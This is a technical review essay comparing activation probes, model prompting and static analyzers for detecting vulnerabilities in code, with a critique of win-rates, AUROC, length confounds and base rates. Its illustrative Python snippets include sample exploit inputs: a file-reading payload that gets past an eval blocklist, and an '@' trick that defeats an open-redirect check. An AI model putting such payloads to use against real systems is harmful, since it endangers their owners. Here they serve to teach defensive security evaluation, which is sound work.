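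The measure is the paired win-rate. For fixes that touch several functions, Wiryadi matched the old and new versions by file and name and averaged the score differences, so each CVE counts once. The table covers only the 147 CVEs with a single changed function. The prompting columns rank each pair by the probability of "yes" relative to "no". An asterisk marks a prompt that the probe beat significantly (p < 0.05).

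| Reviewer model | Probe win-rate (95% interval) | Prompt, no examples | Prompt, few examples | Prompt, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% (52.8–68.8) | 43.8%* | 44.5%* | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% (57.8–73.7) | 49.0% | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% (52.7–68.5) | 33.6%* | 35.4%* | 44.7%* |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% (58.6–74.3) | 48.6%* | 45.6%* | 53.1% |
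| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% (55.2–70.9) | 50.3% | 49.3%* | 56.2% |

Every probe beats chance, but not by much. Even the best one ranks a third of the pairs in the wrong order, and for two models the interval's lower bound is less than three percentage points above 50%. Win-rates across all 234 CVEs are similar, at 62 to 69%. All five probes were tested on the same 147 pairs, so their results are not independent.

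The win-rates exclude exact ties. The width of the intervals suggests that each probe tied on between 4 and 14 pairs. Counting each tie as half a win would not lower any win-rate by more than two points.

### How much the prompt matters

Wiryadi's basic prompt tells the model to act as a security code reviewer and answer YES or NO. The few-shot version adds worked examples of vulnerable and fixed code from weakness types not in the test. The chain-of-thought version asks for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict.

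The probe has the higher win rate in all 15 comparisons in the table. To test whether each lead could be due to chance, Wiryadi used McNemar's test, which counts only the CVEs where one method ranks the pair correctly and the other doesn't. The probe's lead is significant for three of the five models when they are given no examples, four when they are given a few, and one when they use chain of thought.

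The probe's other four leads over chain of thought range from 3 to 14 points, and 147 pairs are too few to settle gaps of that size. If the two methods disagreed on 70 pairs, the probe would have to be right on 44 of them, a lead of 12 points, to reach significance. The required lead grows if they disagree more often. The data therefore don't show whether chain of thought is worse than the probe or just as good.

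The one significant win over chain of thought is on DeepSeek-Coder, and it is the least informative of the five. Without examples, this model ranked only 33.6% of pairs correctly. Reversing its ranking would give about 66%, more than its probe achieved, so its yes/no probability responds to the difference between the two versions, but in the wrong direction. One possible reason is that fixed code contains more visible security checks, such as path checks and escaping, which makes the model more likely to call it vulnerable. Wiryadi did not test this. DeepSeek-Coder also gave no verdict in 16% of cases when prompted without examples, so its prompted win-rates rest on fewer pairs.

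The written verdict does far worse than the probability behind it. The models gave the same answer for the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function in 90 to 97% of cases without examples, 86 to 93% with a few examples, and 72 to 86% with chain of thought. Across all pairs, they said yes to the vulnerable version and no to the fix only 1 to 13% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

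Wiryadi rightly doesn't use win-rate to compare these verdicts with the probe, because if a model ties on 95% of the 147 pairs, only seven are left to rank. With few-shot prompts, the win-rate on pairs that weren't tied ranged from 10% to 85% across models.

The probe has a modest advantage over the model's yes/no probability, which is a fairer baseline than the written verdict because it preserves small differences that the verdict loses.

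### One probe for each weakness type

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, by Yu, Mangal and colleagues, came out a year earlier, in July 2025. It is mainly about steering a model towards secure code, but it starts with a detection experiment on all nine of SVEN's weakness types, four mostly in Python and five mostly in C.

Yu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each weakness type, on about 50 to 150 functions each, using the activation at the last token. They gave the model a description of the weakness, two vulnerable and two secure examples, and then the function, and asked whether the function had that weakness. This gave the model more help than Wiryadi's prompts did. It could also help the probe, because the description and examples come before the code and so affect the activations.

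| Model | Prompted accuracy | Linear probe, code only | Linear probe, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51% | 66% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40% | 75% | 82% |

The averages in the last column are mislabelled in either the paper's appendix or its main text. The appendix gives them for a probe on compressed activations and gives 72, 76 and 78% for the ordinary linear probe, while the main text reverses the two. Either way, the probes beat the prompt by a wide margin.

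The 14B model's 40% is below chance because 27% of its answers were unusable and counted as wrong. Of the usable answers, about 55% were right. Accuracy also varied widely between weaknesses, which the averages don't show. Yu and colleagues also prompted the 32B model from the same family but report no probe for it. The 32B model called nearly every C function secure, vulnerable or not, but on SQL injection it recognised 99% of the vulnerable functions and 68% of the secure ones, for an accuracy of about 84%. For that weakness, simply asking the larger model worked about as well as the best average in the table.

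The probes' test set was tiny. Every accuracy for a single weakness is a multiple of 10%, and the F1 scores also fit a test set of five vulnerable and five secure functions per weakness. That makes about 90 functions per model, which gives the 82% a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. On the 14B model, the probe for SQL injection labelled all ten functions correctly and the one for out-of-bounds reads labelled six, so the best and worst weakness types differ by only four functions. The prompted accuracies are not multiples of 10% and seem to come from a larger sample. If so, the table's first column describes different functions from the other two.

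The train-test split is a bigger concern. Yu and colleagues divided the functions at random within each weakness type, and they don't mention keeping functions from the same project, or even a function and its fix, on the same side. The training data may therefore have included near-copies of test functions, which could have raised or lowered the results.

Wiryadi's most comparable result is the accuracy on held-out SVEN functions, which is 76% (7B) and 74% (14B) for the two Qwen models that both studies used, against 79% and 82% here. Since Wiryadi did group the functions by project, leakage is unlikely to explain most of the probes' success in the earlier study. Wiryadi's win-rates of 61 to 67% are not comparable with these accuracies because they come from a different task on unfamiliar weakness types.

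### Do models hold security information that their answers omit?

Both papers conclude that they do. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing code models as "often aware" of vulnerabilities while generating them.

A model computes its activations from the code, so they almost inevitably contain much of what anyone could work out about whether the code is vulnerable. That information is interesting only if the activations make a vulnerability easier to detect than the raw text does and the model's answer fails to reflect it.

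The paired design rules out the possibility that a probe merely learned which projects, tasks or coding styles tend to be insecure. Such a probe would score near 50%, because both versions of a function share these. Wiryadi also tests on unseen weakness types, which rules out a probe that only recognises, say, unescaped SQL.

Pairing does not control for features that fixes share, such as added code. Cichoń and Dmitruk scored 1,000 C/C++ pairs with six open models and, like Wiryadi, kept each project on one side of the split. The linear probes ranked 81 to 82% of pairs correctly, against 50 to 57% for the models' written verdicts and 45 to 55% for their yes/no probabilities. The rule that picks the shorter version does better than the probes, getting about nine in ten of these pairs right, so the probe result may not be the large improvement on Wiryadi's that it appears to be.

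To reduce the effect of length, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked separately at 564 pairs whose two versions differ in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe ranked 78% of these pairs correctly. A simple text classifier (tf-idf), which weights how often each identifier and symbol occurs and uses no language model, ranked 64% correctly. This is the best evidence that the activations contain information beyond length and word counts. But on the 125 pairs where the fix made the function shorter, the median probe fell to 55%, close to chance. The probes seem to recognise the kind of code that fixes add, such as a bounds check, more than the flaw itself. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that they did not train a probe only on length-matched pairs or test one on a network with random weights. The random-weights test would show how much the model's training contributes.

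Wiryadi does not report a length-rule or text-classifier baseline. A probe that lowers its score when a function contains extra checking code would also do well on unseen weakness types, without representing any of those weaknesses. Running both baselines on the same 147 pairs would take little compute. Without them, it is unclear how much of the 61 to 67% they would explain.

The probe also had an advantage over prompting that is unrelated to activations, because it learned from hundreds of labelled functions while the prompt contained a handful at most. Even a little labelled data could help prompting considerably, since knowing to reverse DeepSeek-Coder's answers would have been enough to outperform its probe. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the same model on the same SVEN functions, or at least calibrate its yes/no probability on them, but neither study does this.

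The models might also have answered correctly if the researchers had prompted them better. Wiryadi tried one basic question with three amounts of help, and Yu and colleagues tried one template. Both worked mostly with fairly small models from 2025 or earlier.

Still, other studies suggest that better questions and better models don't easily close the gap:

- Lbath and Amini used newer models and a prompt with much more context. Asked directly with this same prompt, the models were 7.4 to 8.7 points less accurate than the probe.
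- *Beyond True or False* (2026) compares a basic prompt with one that names the weakness type. Fewer than 30% of responses reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the patched version. For Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, F1 was around 60 to 65% for the verdict alone but about 29 to 50% when the reasoning also had to be sound.
- Cichoń and Dmitruk ran seven models through commercial interfaces on their 1,000 pairs. The best, Grok 4.3, got both verdicts right for 25% of pairs and both wrong for 4%. With ties counted as coin flips, that is a win-rate of about 61%, well below the probes on much smaller models. They too used only one prompt.

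Even a probe that clearly outperforms every prompt would not show that the model uses the information. Wendlinger and colleagues test whether it does by changing the activations. They average a layer's activations over secure examples, subtract the average over insecure ones, and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes code. They report that the generated code becomes more secure and still works.

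The equivalent experiment by Yu and colleagues gave a mixed result. On the 7B model, all four kinds of correction raised the share of programs that CodeQL considers secure, from 76.8% to between 82.9% and 85.7%. If the correction vectors captured what the model uses to write secure code, reversing them should have made its code less secure. Reversing two of the four lowered the share by about one percentage point, but reversing the other two raised it by 2 to 4 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that the reversed corrections partly cancelled out, because they added those for all nine weakness types at once. Evidence from steering a model as it writes code also doesn't explain why a model reviewing code answers as it does.

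### Neither study tests a static analyzer

Wiryadi mentions static analyzers only in the introduction, noting their high false positive rate in earlier work, and does not run one on the PatchEval pairs. Yu and colleagues use CodeQL only to evaluate the code that their steered models generate, and do not compare it with the probes on the SVEN functions. Neither paper therefore supports the claim that a probe detects more vulnerabilities than a static analyzer.

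Lbath and Amini compared probes with static analyzers on C/C++ code. On PrimeVul's 435 test pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, their probes labelled 58.9 to 60.0% of functions correctly, depending on the underlying model. Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder scored 50.8 to 51.3%. An analyzer that raises no alert on either version, or the same alert on both, scores exactly 50%, so these analyzers' scores are consistent with rarely detecting the change a fix makes. Lbath and Amini's probes are much more flexible than Wiryadi's probe, which received Semgrep's findings as part of its input.

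These numbers may not hold for Python. Bandit and CodeQL can both distinguish `find_user` from its repaired version, but how often they would do so on Wiryadi's 147 pairs is unknown. A fair test would have to give CodeQL the whole project, even though the probe is given only the function, because the untrusted input often enters outside the function that the fix changes.

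## Why ranking a pair does not give a yes-or-no detector

A win-rate measures how well a detector chooses between two versions of a function when one is known to be vulnerable. A developer who receives `find_user` from a coding assistant has only one version and wants to know whether it is safe. Melo and colleagues tested the same models on both tasks. The activations ranked the two versions correctly in up to 88% of pairs, but the best AUROC on single functions was 0.648.

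### The vulnerability direction

The study covers eight open-weight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters and C functions from DeltaSecommits, SVEN and PreciseBugs. For the ranking task, Melo and colleagues did not train a classifier. At each layer they averaged the activations of the vulnerable functions (v̄) and of the fixed functions (s̄), and normalised the difference:

d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖.

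This unit vector, d, is the vulnerability direction. A function with activation h gets the score h·d, its position along that direction, and a pair counts as correct if the vulnerable version scores higher. The direction is computed from training pairs, and the result is the paired win-rate on held-out pairs.

Each vulnerable function has exactly one fixed partner, so the direction v̄ − s̄ equals the average within-pair difference between vulnerable and fixed code. Whatever the two versions share, such as the task, the naming style and most of the code, cancels out.

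On the 1,618 DeltaSecommits pairs, the win rate was 87 to 88% from layer 3 to layer 23 and fell to 70% at layer 27. On SVEN, it peaked at 86 to 87%. The win rate averaged over layers 3 to 23 was 85.9% for the 7B versions of Qwen2.5, CodeLlama and StarCoder2, 85.6% for their 13B to 15B versions, and 83.2% for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder.

The AUROC of 0.648 for single functions comes from a logistic regression probe trained on the same kind of data, with the fixed versions as the secure examples.

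A third experiment used only vulnerable functions and tested whether a probe could tell one weakness type from another. The median AUROC across pairs of types was 0.877. Most pairs scored above 0.85, but pairs of similar memory errors scored between 0.58 and 0.72. These results don't show that the models recognise flaws, because code that builds a database query looks different from code that copies bytes into a buffer, whether or not either is safe. Melo and colleagues call this functional encoding. The same probe would probably do about as well on the fixed functions, but they did not test this.

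### How both results can be true

A simple model, which is an illustration and not part of the paper, shows how a detector can rank most pairs correctly and still do badly on single functions. Suppose that the two versions in a pair get these scores:

vulnerable version = c + δ + e₁

fixed version = c + e₂

Here c is the context that both versions share, δ is the shift that the vulnerability adds, and e₁ and e₂ are noise. Let c, e₁ and e₂ be independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation τ for c across pairs and σ for each noise term.

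Within a pair the context cancels, which leaves a difference of δ + e₁ − e₂. Its mean is δ and its standard deviation is σ√2, so

win-rate = Φ(δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A win-rate of 87.5% requires the value in brackets to be 1.15. That gives σ = 0.61δ.

AUROC compares a vulnerable function with a secure one from a different pair, so the contexts no longer cancel. The difference is c₁ − c₂ + δ + e₁ − e₂, and

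AUROC = Φ(δ / √(2τ² + 2σ²)).

An AUROC of 0.648 requires a value of 0.38, which gives τ² + σ² = δ² / (2 × 0.38²) = 3.46δ². Subtracting σ² = 0.38δ² leaves τ² = 3.08δ², so τ, the standard deviation due to context, is about 1.8 times δ, the shift in score due to the vulnerability.

In this example, a vulnerability raises a function's score by 10 points. A function that handles database queries might have a context of +18 and score about 18 once repaired. A function that formats dates might have a context of −18 and score about −8 while vulnerable. Any threshold low enough to catch the vulnerable date function also flags the repaired query function. If half the functions are vulnerable, the best threshold in this model labels 61% of them all correctly. A stricter threshold that flags 10% of secure functions catches 23% of vulnerable ones.

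The experiment on weakness types suggests that the context comes from the kind of code. Activations differ greatly between kinds of code, and those differences remain when a detector evaluates one function at a time.

The factor of 1.8 is only a rough guide, because the model above assumes that one score produced both the win-rate and the AUROC, whereas the paper computed them from differently processed activations. The win-rate uses raw activations. For the AUROC, Melo and colleagues standardised the activations, reduced them to 50 principal components (the directions in which the training functions vary most) and then fitted the probe. If h·d had an AUROC of 0.60 on single functions, τ would be 2.7δ, and at 0.70 it would be 1.2δ. The normal distributions are also an approximation, since most of the within-pair differences plotted in the paper are close to zero.

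Compression could also have lowered the AUROC. The 50 principal components retain 61.3% of the variance. They capture the largest differences between functions, which are mostly differences in context, so some of the smaller vulnerability shift may have been discarded. Using 100 components changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, which makes a large loss less likely, but a test without compression is still needed. The appendix to *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* suggests that compression removed useful information from its own probes, but this is weak evidence because the labels on that paper's averages conflict.

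### Security, length or editing

The single-function result depends on the data split and the pooling method. Keeping both versions of a function in the same fold raised the AUROC by 0.055 for last-token pooling and by 0.016 for mean pooling. This is consistent with a probe that, when the pair is split, memorises one version and mislabels its near-copy. The choice of pooling method mattered more, changing the AUROC by 0.117. By comparison, the eight models' length-corrected peak AUROCs all lie between 0.641 and 0.657.

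Length is a harder problem. Vulnerable functions in DeltaSecommits are 20% longer on average than the fixed ones, unlike in PrimeVul, where fixes usually add code. A few fixes that delete a lot of code could produce this difference even if most fixes add lines, so the average doesn't show how often ranking a pair by length would be correct.

Melo and colleagues describe a control that regresses the activations on token count, separately for vulnerable and fixed functions, and recomputes the direction from the residuals. If they did exactly this, using ordinary regression with an intercept, the residuals would average zero in each group, so the direction v̄ − s̄ would also be zero. Presumably they removed only the part of the activations that varies with length.

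The paper supports this with AUROCs on single functions, which stayed at 0.64 to 0.66 after the length correction. Those figures don't rule out an effect of length on the win-rate for pairs. Two unrelated functions can differ in length by a factor of ten, and the difference is then little help in telling which one is vulnerable. Within a pair the difference is small, but if the vulnerable function is usually the longer one, or usually the shorter one, length could produce a high win-rate. The paper reports no win-rate after the correction, and none for a rule that uses length alone.

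Length is a practical concern because averaged activations can encode the token count. In many language models, the first token has a much larger activation than the others, so its share of the average shrinks as a function gets longer. Cichoń and Dmitruk warn that mean-pooled activations depend on length. In their C/C++ pairs, the fixed version is longer 87.5% of the time, almost exactly the win-rate that Melo and colleagues report. The datasets differ and this may be a coincidence, but it would be easy to test on DeltaSecommits a rule that picks the longer version as the fixed one.

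Even a direction that doesn't depend on length may partly capture code changes in general rather than security. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this, since every pair in their data shows a function before and after a change. Later versions may contain more error handling or newer library calls regardless of any vulnerability. To separate security from general code changes, they would need pairs from ordinary refactoring, but they found little suitable data. The one C++ refactoring set they mention has 16 examples.

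Cichoń and Dmitruk's results support the same conclusion for fixes that add code. Their probes outperformed a simple text classifier on pairs of similar length, but when the two versions differed in length by more than 20%, both methods ranked about 85% of pairs correctly. A high win-rate on such pairs therefore doesn't require a language model.

### Would a better probe close the gap?

Melo and colleagues also trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, on the same representations in case the information was encoded nonlinearly. Its peak AUROC was 0.635 to 0.644, no better than the linear probe's 0.648. The probe's linearity is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, although this result covers only a network of this size. No network, however, can recover information lost by averaging over all the tokens.

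They list several richer methods that they did not test:

- larger nonlinear probes
- pooling that learns which tokens matter, or probes that score each token
- training objectives that contrast the two versions of a function
- prompts that give the model more context about the code

Other studies have tried some of these on different data, without large improvements. Lbath and Amini's attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, correctly classified at most 60% of the functions in PrimeVul's test pairs. This is close to the worked model's 61% for an AUROC of 0.648, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

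*PatchCon* (2026) uses a contrastive objective to train a whole 125-million-parameter encoder on vulnerable and patched functions from the Linux kernel. The result is a fine-tuned model, not a probe on frozen activations. It ranks 12% of pairs in the wrong order, but most of its failures come from giving both versions of a function the same label, so training on pairs evidently doesn't guarantee a usable threshold.

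Cichoń and Dmitruk tried an activation oracle, a version of the model with an added component that answers questions in plain language about activations fed into it. When asked whether the code behind the activations contained a vulnerability, the oracle ranked 43 to 52% of pairs correctly, around chance. Its answers also barely depended on whether the code ended with a bounds check or a null check, although the activations came from the last 50 tokens up to the change. The oracle had no training on labelled vulnerabilities, so this result is better evidence about asking general questions than about what a trained readout could achieve.

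### Why Wiryadi's results look different

Wiryadi's probes ranked only 61 to 67% of pairs correctly, compared with 83 to 88% for Melo and colleagues, mainly because Wiryadi's test was harder. Melo and colleagues tested on held-out pairs from the dataset they trained on, while Wiryadi used a different dataset and weakness types absent from training. The new weakness types can explain only part of the difference, because Wiryadi's probes ranked 65 to 80% of pairs correctly even on PatchEval vulnerabilities whose types did appear in training, though this set also includes fixes that change several functions.

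Wiryadi also had only a few hundred training functions and, unlike Melo and colleagues, kept training and test projects separate. Project overlap isn't needed for a high win-rate, since Cichoń and Dmitruk also separated projects and got 81 to 82% on C/C++ with ordinary logistic regression. The remaining possible explanations are the change of dataset, the amount of training data, the language and the length cue, and no experiment separates their effects.

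The order is reversed on single functions, where Wiryadi's probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85 on held-out SVEN functions, compared with 0.648. The poor result in C therefore does not show a general limit on linear probes. In terms of the worked model, the four Python weakness types involve a narrower range of code, so the context may vary less and make the vulnerability easier to detect. Wiryadi also used maximum pooling in most cases and no compression. In preliminary runs, though, the probes scored at chance on weakness types found mainly in C and C++, and Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the small sample or the weaknesses themselves were responsible.

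If context is the main obstacle, a separate probe for each kind of code should work better than one probe for all code. The accuracies of the single-weakness probes in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* fit this explanation, but they are weak evidence for it because the test sets are tiny.

### High scores on C/C++ in *LPASS*

*LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on C/C++, with 86.9% accuracy at identifying weakness types among functions from BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. For the simpler task of deciding whether a function is vulnerable, F1 was 95.3 to 99.5% before compression.

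*LPASS* uses linear probes to predict two measures of code complexity: the number of independent paths through a function, and a score based on its operators and operands. Wiryadi cites it as an earlier use of linear probes to classify vulnerabilities, but fine-tuned models did the classification and achieved the high detection scores. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues used the probes' predictions to decide how many layers they could remove from a model before fine-tuning it. They cut 13 of the 18 layers in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and 8 of the 24 in BERT.

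The task is also different, because it involves naming the weakness type. Melo and colleagues found this comparatively easy, because different types occur in different kinds of code. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues split the data at random, so functions from the same project or commit could appear in both the training and test sets.

Their labels are also a problem, because most of the PrimeVul functions they count as vulnerable must be labeled benign in PrimeVul itself. They treat a function as non-vulnerable only if it has no CWE entry, and they count at least 76,543 functions with one of the ten most common CWE types. PrimeVul contains only 6,968 vulnerable functions.

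The F1 for vulnerable against non-vulnerable code is easier to check because the paper breaks down Gemma's predictions on DiverseVul. The validation set has 8,675 vulnerable functions and 1,000 non-vulnerable ones. Gemma assigned a weakness to 455 of the non-vulnerable functions, a false positive rate of 45.5%. These counts give an F1 of 96%, but flagging every function would give 94.5%.

Cichoń and Dmitruk found the same weakness in F1 when half the functions are vulnerable. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 rose with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) but was almost unrelated to the share in which it classified both correctly (0.16). GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 on their pooled pairs, 0.67, which is also the score a model would get by flagging every function. It flagged both versions in 82% of pairs.

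The choice of examples can also inflate the difference between vulnerable and secure code. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) reports a difference of more than one standard deviation in the size of Gemma-2-2b's activations at layer 2, but it compares only functions that the model had already classified correctly. This leaves out the cases that are hardest to classify.

### Scoring a change

A ranking is useful when there is something to compare with, as in code review, where a proposed change comes with the code it replaces. Melo and colleagues suggest computing the shift along the vulnerability direction from the old version to the new one, and flagging changes that move towards the vulnerable side. They did not test this on real reviews.

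The win-rate overstates how well a detector that compares a function's old and new versions would work, because it is measured on pairs in which one version is vulnerable and the other is fixed. Most proposed changes neither add nor remove a vulnerability. If these neutral changes move the score only by noise, a threshold of zero in the worked model would flag 87.5% of changes that introduce a vulnerability, but also half of all neutral changes. Raising the threshold until it flags 10% of neutral changes would reduce the share of vulnerable changes caught to 45%. That is still almost twice the 23% caught by scoring single functions at the same false positive rate, because comparing with the old version removes the effect of context on the score.

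Even this estimate holds only if introducing a vulnerability is the reverse of fixing one. Developers occasionally introduce vulnerabilities by deleting a bounds check, but more often by adding a feature without one. If a probe's direction partly tracks the checks and extra lines that fixes add, the probe could score a function as safer because the new feature made it longer. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes did little better than chance when a fix removed code. A review tool would need testing on commits that introduced vulnerabilities, mixed with ordinary changes of similar size.

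A function written from scratch, such as the first version of `find_user`, has no earlier version whose score can be subtracted. Melo and colleagues mention a calibrated comparison set as an alternative, meaning other code whose scores show what is normal for that kind of function. A team could ask the model for several solutions to the same task and rank them, but these differ in more than their security, and the safest may still be vulnerable.

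## Static analyzers on generated code with independent labels

A static analyzer can check `find_user` without an earlier version to compare it with. A rule either matches the code or doesn't, so there is no score to calibrate. Two studies compare analyzer results with independent labels on generated code. Firouzi and Ghafari used human labels and found that Semgrep missed 46% of the vulnerable programs and CodeQL missed 66%. Lunghi and colleagues used tests, exploits and a validated judge, and found that Semgrep and Bandit together missed 6% to 96%, depending mostly on the benchmark.

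### Human labels on GPT-4o's programs

Firouzi and Ghafari ran both tools on the 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written and revised. The reviewers had judged 39% of them vulnerable.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both tools raise an alert | 30% | 76% |

Semgrep flagged 40% of the programs, which nearly matches the reviewers' total. Anyone who saw only the totals would think that Semgrep was very accurate. But its recall and precision imply roughly these counts for every 100 programs:

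| | Vulnerable | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep raises an alert | 21 | 19 | 40 |
| Semgrep raises no alert | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

The 19 false alarms nearly cancel out the 18 misses, so the total number of alerts is almost right even though 37 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. A study that ranks code generators by alert rate has to assume that false alarms and misses offset each other to the same degree for every generator.

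The paper reports that Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on 65% of the programs and CodeQL on 61%. The CodeQL figure conflicts with the tool's reported recall and precision, which imply about 68% agreement. Neither result is impressive, since a tool that never raised an alert would agree with the reviewers on 61% of the programs.

Counting only the programs that both tools flag raises precision to 76% but misses 70% of the vulnerable ones. Counting the programs that either tool flags would catch 58% (54 + 34 − 30), so adding CodeQL to Semgrep gains only four points of recall, because Semgrep already catches most of the vulnerable programs that CodeQL catches in this corpus.

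Because the human labels cover only each task's target weakness, nobody checked the tools' many alerts about other weaknesses. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) used a more lenient standard. A human expert read the alerts on a sample of generated projects and decided whether the code really had each reported weakness. By this standard, CodeQL's precision was 82% and Semgrep's 74%. An audit of alerts can't measure recall, because it doesn't count the flaws the tools missed.

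### A dangerous call and a missing check

Rahman and colleagues show a program in which a model evaluates a user's arithmetic with `eval`, a Python function that runs any expression it receives. A shortened version, written for illustration, might look like this:

```python
def calculate(expression):
    blocked = ["import", "os", "exec"]
    if any(word in expression for word in blocked):
        return None
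    return eval(expression)
```

The blocklist is incomplete. The input `open('/etc/passwd').read()` contains none of the three words, so the function returns the contents of a system file. Semgrep and Bandit both have rules for `eval`, and Semgrep's rule `eval-detected` matches the last line. The match doesn't depend on whether the blocklist is sufficient, so the rule would raise the same alert on a program whose check stopped every attack.

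Firouzi and Ghafari describe a flaw that both of their tools missed. GPT-4o repeatedly wrote a function that was supposed to redirect visitors only to addresses on example.com. This is again a simplified version:

```python
def go():
    url = request.args.get("url", "")
    if re.match(r"https://example\.com", url):
        return redirect(url)
    return "Blocked", 400
```

The regular expression checks only the start of the address. In a web address, text between the slashes and an `@` is login information, not the site's name, so `https://example.com@evil.com` passes the test and sends the visitor to evil.com. The code is missing a check of the host itself, such as `urlparse(url).hostname == "example.com"`.

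No call in this function is dangerous in the way `eval` is. The secure version makes the same call, as with the tar archive. Here both versions also test the address first, so an analyzer would have to determine which tests are sufficient. GPT-4o found and fixed the remaining problems when the researchers mentioned open redirects and encoding tricks.

Rahman and colleagues argue that the main kind of flaw in generated code is a missing step, such as hashing a password without a salt, the random value that makes identical passwords produce different hashes. Among the programs they labelled using tests, analyzers reported the relevant CWE in only 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones.

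In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets, and 654 samples produced no alert of any severity. A language model proposed possible flaws in these 654 files, and a second agent built on the same model wrote exploits and ran them in an isolated container. For 83 files (12.7%), the exploits worked in at least three of five attempts. Including files with partial evidence brings the total to 95.

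The successful exploits included 15 for predictable random numbers (CWE-338), nine for password hashes that can be computed too quickly (CWE-916) and six for missing authorization (CWE-862). Neither analyzer reported any of these CWEs in the 1,355 samples. For CWE-338, this may be partly due to labeling, because Bandit reported the closely related CWE-330 elsewhere.

Of the 120 confirmed flaws, 106 came from RedCode, a dataset of deliberately risky programs, so the 12.7% is not an estimate for everyday generated code. On SecurityEval, the dataset most like ordinary programming tasks, the agents confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected flaws. The same model proposed and verified each flaw, so it may have made the same mistakes in both steps. The agents confirmed every suspected flaw in both weak-randomness categories, perhaps because they only had to show that a program uses an ordinary random number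 generator. They may also have missed real flaws, because they tested only those suspected in the first step.

### Why recall ranges from 4% to 94%

Lunghi and colleagues had three models write programs for SecEvalPlus, BaxBench and RiskyPy. They flagged a program if Bandit or Semgrep raised an alert, and compared these flags with each benchmark's security oracle. The table covers only programs that worked. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and Qwen2.5-72B, it pools three runs of the same tasks.

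| Benchmark | Model | Working programs | Base rate | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 102 | 87.3% | 5.9% | 83.3% | 5.6% |
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 347 | 62.0% | 3.5% | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 280 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 80.0% | 5.3% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 70.0% | 87.5% |
| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 | 41.0% | 34.3% | 38.6% | 32.4% |
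| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 67 | 61.2% | 37.3% | 68.0% | 41.5% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 56.6% | 75.5% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 211 | 45.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% | 93.8% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 181 | 58.0% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 81.0% |

Precision is misleading here without the base rate. In the first row, 83.3% of flagged programs are insecure, which sounds excellent until one notices that 87.3% of all the working programs are. Picking programs at random would have done slightly better. Recall is misleading without the share of programs flagged, because a tool that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Bayes' rule connects the four numbers:

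precision / base rate = recall / share flagged.

This ratio is called the lift. At a lift of 1, a flagged program is no more likely to be insecure than any other. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the lift is 1.05 on RiskyPy, where recall is 93.8%, and 0.94 on BaxBench, where recall is 32.4%. The alerts were almost uninformative in both cases, despite the large difference in recall. In Firouzi and Ghafari's corpus, the lift is about 1.3 for Semgrep and 1.7 for CodeQL.

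Lift can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate. That limit is only 1.15 in the table's first row, so even a perfect tool couldn't score much above 1 there. The precision figures on SecEvalPlus are also based on only 6, 12 and 15 flagged programs, but recall is clearly low. The analyzers missed more than 94% of the insecure programs, because many SecEvalPlus tasks target weaknesses that leave no pattern in the code.

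Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) built RiskyPy by listing twelve risky areas of Python programming, such as shell commands, database queries and the evaluation of code at run time. They had a language model write tasks that combine one to three of these areas, then dropped the tasks that a small model could not solve. *RiskyPy* describes a version with 101 tasks instead of the 73 used here.

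The last filter, which requires an analyzer alert on a trial solution, removed only 12 of the 298 combinations, while 105 passed every check. The choice of areas probably raised the recall more than this filter did, since these are the areas that analyzer rules cover. Four weaknesses (command injection, poor input validation, SQL injection and unsafe deserialization) make up 61% of the alerts on the finished tasks. None of the alerts are for missing authorization or cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests.

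The analyzers caught nearly all the insecure programs, but 39 to 52% of the programs they flagged were secure. This is because some tasks require a dangerous operation, and the analyzers flag it whether or not the program handles it safely. For example, many RiskyPy tasks ask for a program that fetches a web address supplied at run time, and a Semgrep rule flags every such request.

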